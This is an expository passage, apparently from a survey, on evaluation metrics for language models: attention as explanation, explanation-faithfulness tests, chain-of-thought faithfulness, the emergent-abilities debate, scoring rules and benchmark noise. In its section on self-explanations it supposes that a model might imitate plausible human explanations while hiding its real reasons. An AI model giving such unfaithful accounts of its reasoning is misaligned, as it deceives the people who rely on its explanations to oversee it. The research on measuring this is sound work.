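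Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions before and after removal, and whether the model's answer changed. In models that weight whole sentences, removing the largest weight usually changed the output distribution more than removing a random one. But the two effects were often nearly equal even when the weights differed by 0.4, and in 84 to 90% of texts neither removal changed the answer.

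Serrano and Smith also removed items until the answer flipped, either in order of attention weight or in order of gradient. For every model that mixed information between neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Flips are useful here because they provide a natural stopping point, which a divergence does not. But Serrano and Smith warn that flips would be too coarse for a task such as translation, where almost any change might alter the output.

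The two studies used different measures but reached similar conclusions, so the choice of measure did not cause the dispute. Counting flips would have made Jain and Wallace's case easier to make, because weights that moved a probability from 0.01 to 0.45 would have counted as leaving the answer unchanged. But when a model is nearly certain, even a large change in logits barely changes the probabilities, so total variation may understate how much some of the alternative weights affected the model.

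In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used Jain and Wallace's measures but objected to their experimental design. Jain and Wallace's search chose new weights for each text separately, without using the part of the model that normally computes them, which made alternatives easy to find. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the model uses their weighted average. It can get 4 by putting all the weight on the second word, or half on each of the others. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which allows far more combinations.

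Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original model's outputs while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the outputs differed by an average total variation of only 0.014, while the attention weights differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 (the maximum is 0.69). So a single model can give similar answers with quite different attention, but the separate searches had made this look much easier than it is.

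Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights were useful to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, and the alternatives lose much of it, although they did just as well on one medical dataset. They conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can offer a plausible account of a prediction, but the alternative weights are a problem for anyone who needs the one true account.

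### Do explanations mention the words that matter?

A language model can also explain its answer in a sentence. In 2023 Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test, which inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the top answer changes but the model's new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation is unfaithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identify two weaknesses in this test. It ignores any shift in probability that doesn't change the model's answer, so it counts a word that raises an answer's probability from 1% to 49% as having no effect. A model can also get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the explanation will then always mention the inserted word.

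Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) asks whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. If $t_i$ is the total variation caused by insertion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise, the score is the ordinary correlation between them:

$$\mathrm{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

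Here is an invented example with four insertions and two possible answers:

| Inserted word | Probability of original answer | Flip? | Total variation | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 to 0.49 | yes | 0.02 | no |
| B | 0.99 to 0.60 | no | 0.39 | yes |
| C | 0.95 to 0.90 | no | 0.05 | no |
| D | 0.90 to 0.30 | yes | 0.60 | yes |

Only A and D count in the original test, so these explanations score 50%. Their CCT is 0.95, because they mention exactly the two words that moved the probabilities most. If mentions were unrelated to influence, the expected CCT would be zero.

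Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models on three datasets: e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), ECQA (common-sense questions with five options) and ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense). In one e-SNLI example, a model read about a carriage pulled by four horses and had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the total variation between its answer probabilities before and after the change was 0.70. The model explained that joyous horses are not scrawny.

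The table gives the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the original test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test, but its CCT is close to zero. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. Replacing total variation with Jensen–Shannon divergence led to similar conclusions.

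### How much the probabilities added

The CCT differs from the original test in two ways. It uses total variation instead of flips, and a correlation instead of a simple percentage. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, separated the effects of these changes by calculating the same correlation with flips for 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The flip version accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from also checking how often explanations mention unimportant words, and using probabilities added little.

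This result depends on the data. In the four-word example, the CCT is 0.95, but the correlation between flips and mentions is zero. With a real model, most random words barely affect the answer, and the few that have large effects often flip it, so the two versions usually agree. They would probably differ more in a test with many moderate shifts.

Another weakness of both correlations is that they depend on how rare influential words are. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that flip its answer and 10% of the others. If half of all insertions cause a flip, the correlation between flips and mentions is 0.70. If only 1.4% do, as for one model on ComVE, the correlation falls to 0.26, although the explanations are just as informative. It falls because most of the words mentioned now have no effect on the answer. This favours models that give short explanations.

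The follow-up study therefore proposes a measure called F-AUROC. Researchers ask a model for explanations of different lengths and plot how often the explanations mention influential words against how often they mention other words. The area under the curve is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones, regardless of how rare flips are. F-AUROC uses only flips, so researchers can apply it to commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

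Larger models also did better in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which asks a model to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then checks whether the answer changes. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% to 89% across the Llama models and from 12% to 87% across the Qwen models. This is also a flip test, so an edit that only lowers the model's confidence counts as a failure.

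Better scores on such tasks don't guarantee honest explanations elsewhere. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, the explanation people find plausible is often the true one. A model could therefore score well by imitating human explanations, and might still hide reasons people would object to.

The tests can also miss influences. If a text already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second one may change neither the answer nor its probability, even if the model uses both. Matching words misses synonyms, and it counts a word as mentioned even when the explanation only calls it irrelevant. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, since they don't examine its internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing a word changes the output, that reveals something about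 how the model reached its answer.

### Cutting and altering written reasoning

Researchers can test a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, more directly because they can change the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. For both tests, they counted how often the final answer matched the original one.

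Each test was summarised by plotting the share of answers that stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained. The area over this curve is zero if the answer never changes, and a larger area means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Task | Area, reasoning cut | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
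| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so reasoning can influence an answer without being useful. The mistake test may overstate this influence somewhat, because the model writes the rest of its reasoning again and could reach a different answer by chance.

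Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often their answers were the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model did. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. But an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning might still describe how the model reached its answer.

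### Accuracy and the same-answer score

A model that is accurate both with and without reasoning must often give the same answer in both cases, just as two accurate models must often agree. If its accuracy is 96% in both cases, as on ARC Easy, at most 8% of its answers can change, however much it relies on its reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often prefer a particular letter, such as A, which also keeps their answers the same. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

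$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of same letters after shuffling}}$$

Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original score but 74% in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues took this as a warning against using the score to measure faithfulness, since a more accurate model doesn't necessarily give less faithful explanations.

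However, the correction itself may create part of this correlation. When the options are reordered, a model that reliably picks the right answer switches to that answer's new letter, so with four options it repeats its old letter only about 25% of the time, while a model that always answers A repeats its letter every time. If both give the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions, the first gets a corrected score of 3.2 and the second 0.8. The limit described above is better evidence that accuracy affects the score, because it follows from the original definition.

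### What the shift in probability can add

Counting matches doesn't detect reasoning that only raises a model's confidence in an answer it already favoured, but total variation would. Lanham and colleagues obtained the probabilities of all the options, so the same experiment could yield both measures. Accuracy would still affect total variation. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.99 before reasoning, reasoning that supports that answer can raise the probability by at most 0.01.

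*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes evidence from a forecasting model's prompt or adds misleading evidence, then measures how far the model's stated probability moves. A fall from 0.70 to 0.55 matters to someone relying on the forecast, even though the event remains more likely than not. A large shift is also a reason to expect a visible change in the written reasoning, much as explanations should mention influential words under the CCT. The study compares the stated shift with the shift in the prediction of a probe, a separate predictor that reads the model's internal activations. This could reveal evidence that affected the model internally but not its stated forecast. Because the study changes the prompt and not the written reasoning, it doesn't directly test whether the forecast depends on that reasoning.

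An unchanged answer can have more than one cause, even when the probabilities are also unchanged. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a word problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the researcher changes the 3 in the model's reasoning to a 7. If the model relies on the altered step, it answers 12. If it ignores the change, or notices the mistake and corrects it, it answers 8. Ignoring the change and correcting it can produce identical final probabilities, but only the former suggests that the model ignored its reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deletes every step after the altered one, so the model has no later steps in which to write a correction.

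That study, like several earlier ones, uses only questions that the model originally answered correctly. This separates poor reasoning from failure at the task, but it may exclude most of the unfaithful cases. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic measures with human judgements of faithfulness and found that 69% of the reasoning judged unfaithful led to wrong answers. Knowing only whether an answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning with a score of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the purpose-built measures did better. Those measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, and none was detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language model asked to judge the reasoning scored 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

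## Accuracy and the sudden appearance of abilities

Researchers also plot accuracy against model size to track how models improve. These plots led to the best-known dispute over threshold summaries, which is about whether large language models gain some abilities suddenly or accuracy makes steady progress look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

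### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. GPT-3's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and the accuracy of Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

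The claim mattered because it suggested that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning, and that failures of current models were weak evidence about future ones. For example, GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings at every size, and its developers thought its design might be the cause. PaLM, a larger model with a broadly similar design, later passed the test.

Wei and colleagues considered whether their metrics had produced the jumps. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives credit only if the whole output is right, so it could hide gradual improvement. They ran two checks on tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests.

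The first check used cross-entropy loss, which here is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer. On all six tasks, the loss improved with model size among models whose usual score stayed near chance. So the smaller models were getting better in a way the usual score didn't measure.

The second check used metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. On three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the jump appeared under every metric that BIG-Bench provided. Wei and colleagues concluded that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because many multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps.

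### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metrics were mainly responsible. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, roughly as $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative.
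2. The probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-L(N)}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. Exact match requires all $k$ tokens of an answer to be right. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this is about $p^k$.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is about $k(1-p)$, which falls in proportion as $p$ rises.

The table shows the effect for answers of five tokens.

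| Probability per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising the probability per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 30 percentage points to exact match, while a further increase half that size, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds about 45.

The formula explains much of one famous jump in accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer had three tokens, the probabilities per token would be the cube roots of these accuracies, or about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. The implied probability per token rose by about 0.19 per doubling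 and then by about 0.13, so its growth slowed slightly while the growth in accuracy sped up.

A longer answer doesn't actually make the curve steeper in this model. Combining steps 1 and 3 gives

$$\text{exact match} \approx \exp\left(-k\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Multiplying the loss by $k$ has the same effect as using a smaller model. On a plot with a logarithmic size axis, the curve for long answers is therefore the curve for short ones shifted to the right. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a five-token answer needs a model about 210 times larger to reach the accuracy of a one-token answer. The flat stretch before a jump is the low end of this curve, shifted into the range of sizes that researchers happened to test.

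Schaeffer and colleagues give two other causes. First, test sets may be too small to measure low accuracies. A model with a true accuracy of 0.03% has a 97% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it seems to lack the ability completely. Second, there are few large models to test. At the time of their paper, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Even a gradual rise in accuracy can look like a jump when there are no measurements across a gap that large.

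The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single option, so the $p^k$ formula doesn't apply. Accuracy on one question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the model's top choice, but averaging over many questions tends to smooth out the jumps, as it does for flip rates in activation patching. The metric alone would produce a sudden rise only if many questions switched from wrong to right at about the same model size.

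### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were more accurate than chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

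Berti and colleagues object that edit distance doesn't measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. The smooth curve is good evidence that the models gradually got more digits right, but it doesn't show that their ability to add improved gradually, since a user usually needs the whole sum to be right.

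They also point out that the plot of accuracy with more test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which can make a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look unremarkable. A logarithmic axis is suitable for showing that small models do better than chance, but not for judging the size of the later improvement. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between their formula and the data. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent.

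Their second test covered BIG-Bench as a whole. If the abilities themselves were emergent, jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of jumps that one of the original researchers had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. That percentage has to be compared with the share of tasks that used those two metrics, because if most tasks did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

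The count of five also depends on a cut-off. For each combination of task, metric and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group counted a result as a jump only if this ratio exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although many people would call the last step a jump.

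Schaeffer and colleagues could change the metric directly for LaMDA because its outputs were public. They took tasks with a jump in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses the probability the model gives each option, and the jumps disappeared.

In their third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures. The average squared error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain this ability suddenly. They produced a similar effect in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only if the network classified several characters in a row correctly.

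The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. The paper acknowledges that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

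The appendix to the 2023 paper also weakens Wei and colleagues' check with partial credit, because it shows that a metric can give partial credit and still produce a jump. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so it is zero if any of those shares is zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly.

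### What a better Brier score means

For a question with the correct answer $y$ and a model that gives each option $o$ the probability $q(o)$, the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_o \left(\mathbf{1}[o = y] - q(o)\right)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a model that is certain of a wrong option scores 2.

The Brier score and accuracy are scoring rules, which grade a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't improve the expected score by reporting something else. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The Brier score and log loss (the negative log-probability of the outcome) are strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the same top answer gets the same score.

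Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The table gives the expected scores for four forecasts. Lower is better for the Brier score and log loss.

| Forecast for heads | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.51 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.78 | 1.85 |

Forecasts of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.99 all give the best possible accuracy, but the other two scores are best only at the true probability, 0.60. A forecast of 0.49 also scores much better than 0.99 on both, although it puts the less likely side of the coin ahead. A very overconfident model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more cautious, even if it gets more answers wrong.

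This matters for the LaMDA result, because a smooth improvement in Brier score need not reflect a smooth improvement in ability.

### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on twelve English and Chinese tasks. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss.

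On eight of the tasks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to find out whether scoring by accuracy had created this threshold. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score also improved at the threshold, but it had already been improving before that point.

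They explain the earlier improvement with two hypothetical models that ignore the questions. Each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. One model always gives the first option a probability of 1. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, so its average is 1.5. The other gives every option 0.25 and always scores 0.75. Both have an accuracy of 25%. Only a score below 0.75 is better than the best uninformed guess, and the tested models didn't reach this until the loss passed the threshold.

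Du and colleagues think the same effect explains why the jumps in LaMDA disappeared. They estimate the chance level in the published Brier plots, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than chance, and the smaller models' smooth improvement would then come entirely from guessing less confidently.

A related objection applies to loss on the correct answer alone. This loss can fall because the model has learned to produce text of the right kind, which also makes the wrong options more likely. Wei and colleagues saw something like this on three multiple-choice tasks, where the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together at first and separated only at the model size where accuracy rose.

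The evidence from Du and colleagues supports a late start more strongly than a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually as the loss fell past the threshold. The flat stretch before it would still make it hard to predict from earlier results when the climb would begin, and this unpredictability was half of the original claim. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text, because both affect the loss.

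### Different results from the same training

Most plots of ability against model size use one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not.

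Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score over many runs then rises steadily from 9% to 81%. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, and may well see a single jump from one to the other.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size. The share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was at the smallest sizes, where going from two layers to three abruptly produced the first runs that could do the task well. Most runs could not do so until the networks were much larger.

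To rule out an effect of exact match, the researchers also recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer. This measure is continuous, yet the runs still formed two groups. Like exact match, it can give a whole answer a bad score because of a single token, but the groups also appeared in other experiments that used ordinary loss.

One of these used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. Training a language model from scratch dozens of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset Qwen's last attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

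| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | near 0% in some runs, 25% or more in the others |
| above 20% | about 25% or more in all runs |

With 10% MMLU questions, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). The distribution of loss on the training text had only one. With 5%, the MMLU loss showed groups among the low-scoring runs that accuracy did not show.

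However, the ability in this experiment was mostly that of answering in the right format. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model near zero was failing to produce a valid option at all. The experiment shows that models can learn the answer format in an all-or-nothing way, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they acquire knowledge or reasoning that way.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a superficial shortcut. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they followed neither rule consistently. The larger models again formed separate groups when measured with a continuous loss.

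Averages over many different models tend to look smooth, as this account would predict. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two sets of public models, of 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. But the models also differed in their training data and methods, so any jumps within individual families could have come at different sizes and averaged out.

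### When facts become worth storing

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition in knowledge acquisition that has a theoretical explanation. They invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained models on the mixture and counted how many of these facts each model could reproduce exactly.

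With a fixed mixture, models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger ones learned most of them. The share of biographies in the training text had a similar threshold. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three seeds. Random guessing would score 0.4%.

| Share of biographies | Accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
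|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

More training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained this model 16 times longer with a share of 20%, which exposed it to each biography about 3,000 times, and it still scored close to zero.

They explain this as a problem of limited capacity. Training reduces the total loss, so a model should use its capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. Suppose successive units of capacity used for web text reduce the loss by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, while each unit used for biographies reduces it by 2. A model with three units should use them all for web text and learn no biographies. The fourth unit and every unit after it reduce the loss more if used for biographies. The total loss falls gradually throughout, but the loss on biographies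 doesn't begin to fall until the fourth unit.

The validation loss, a continuous measure, also showed the transition. This result addresses the first step of the argument that jumps are a mirage, which relies on the loss falling smoothly with model size. That smooth fall is well established for the average over a large body of text. But an ability may depend on a small part of that text, where the loss can stay flat and then drop while the overall average stays smooth.

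The explanation also suggested that training on fewer biographies, each repeated more often, would raise accuracy, because learning each fact would then reduce the loss more. For a model with 410 million parameters and biographies making up 20% of its training data, halving the number of biographies from 1.28 million to 640,000 raised accuracy from 0.4% to 37%. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

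The biographies are an artificial case with thousands of equally useful facts, which should make a sharp threshold more likely. Real facts vary in how often they appear, so a model might acquire them piece by piece. Still, exact match alone can't explain the jumps in this experiment. Berti and colleagues argue that no performance curve is enough to establish whether an ability is emergent. They also want evidence of a change in the model's internal mechanisms, which researchers have for only a few abilities.

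### Predicting accuracy from scale

A developer may care less about whether an ability appears suddenly than about whether anyone could have predicted it. Schaeffer returned to this question with a different team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy into steps and looked for the one that makes it hard to predict:

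1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Record whether the correct option has the largest share, which gives accuracy. The Brier score uses the shares themselves.

They used models from five families and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the score at each step and the amount of computation used to train the model. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it doesn't change the order of the models. After the third step, only about 40% had a correlation above 0.75. Moving from shares to the Brier score had little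 further effect, but moving to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

Much of the damage therefore came before any threshold was applied. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for the listed options is a continuous step, but it makes the score depend on the wrong options too. An invented question with four options shows how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
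| Probability of the right option | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.090, 0.030, 0.020 |
| Log-probability of the right option | −3.9 | −2.8 |
| Right option's share | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the right option three times as much probability, so that option's log-probability is much better. But one wrong option has gained even more, so accuracy, the Brier score and the right option's share of the probability given to all the options get worse. To predict these three measures, a researcher would also have to predict how much probability each wrong option will gain.

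This qualifies the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics would probably be better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it correlated with computation no better than the shares it is based on, and often slightly worse. The log-probability of the right answer was much easier to predict, but it leaves out the probabilities of the other options, which also determine whether the model is right.

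The correlations are for single questions, but benchmark scores average over hundreds or thousands of them. Many irregularities on individual questions should cancel out, so a benchmark may be more predictable than most of its questions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks.

### Noise in benchmark accuracy

Even a perfect prediction of a model's true accuracy would not match its measured accuracy exactly, because a benchmark is a limited sample of questions. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error is

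$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so the standard error at 50% accuracy would be almost 9 points. Anyone who searches many such results for jumps will find some by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2023 that BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations.

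Developers often need to choose between two training runs that differ only slightly. Testing both on the same questions helps, because the questions on which both are right or both are wrong then add no noise to the difference. A continuous score can help further. Suppose run B does slightly better than run A on 1,000 questions:

| | Change from A to B | Standard error | Change divided by standard error |
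|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (20 questions gained, 10 lost) | +1.0 points | 0.55 points | 1.8 |
| Probability of the right option (the change varies by 10 points between questions) | +2.0 points | 0.32 points | 6.3 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, while the difference in probability almost certainly isn't. The accuracy comparison depends only on the 30 questions whose result changed, whereas the probability comparison uses all 1,000. But the probability comparison shows only that B gives the correct answers more probability. If that improvement came mostly from questions A already answered correctly, B might be no more accurate.

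Neither measure accounts for variation between seeds. The standard errors above describe how precisely the test measures these two models, but another run of the same training could give different results. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy varied between seeds by about 3 points above the threshold and hardly at all below it. Zhao and colleagues' runs varied far more, splitting into successes and failures. A developer who wants to know whether one training method is better than another needs several runs of each, however precise the score.

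Developers often test mixtures of training data on small models before they train a large one, and these trials can also mislead them. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model below the threshold size learned almost nothing from the biographies, so a developer running a trial at that size would have reason to leave them out, although a larger model could learn most of them from the same mixture. The validation loss has a threshold too, so measuring loss instead of accuracy would not reliably correct the mistake.

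## One output versus the probability of a behaviour

A benchmark usually scores one output per question. A single output can be a poor guide to whether a model ever does something, such as revealing a private phone number. The number may be absent from that output even if the model would give it once in every thousand attempts.

Greedy decoding would never reveal this behaviour, because it produces the same output every time. Sampling can reveal it. If each output shows the behaviour with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ outputs is

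$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 per output, the chance of seeing it at least once is 10% after 100 outputs, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A service that handles a million such requests can be expected to produce the behaviour about 1,000 times.

A single output can also exaggerate a behaviour. Suppose a model starts to help with a request 51% of the time and starts to refuse it 49% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model helps every time, so a test based on greedy decoding would put the rate of help at 100%.

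### Memorised passages that greedy decoding misses

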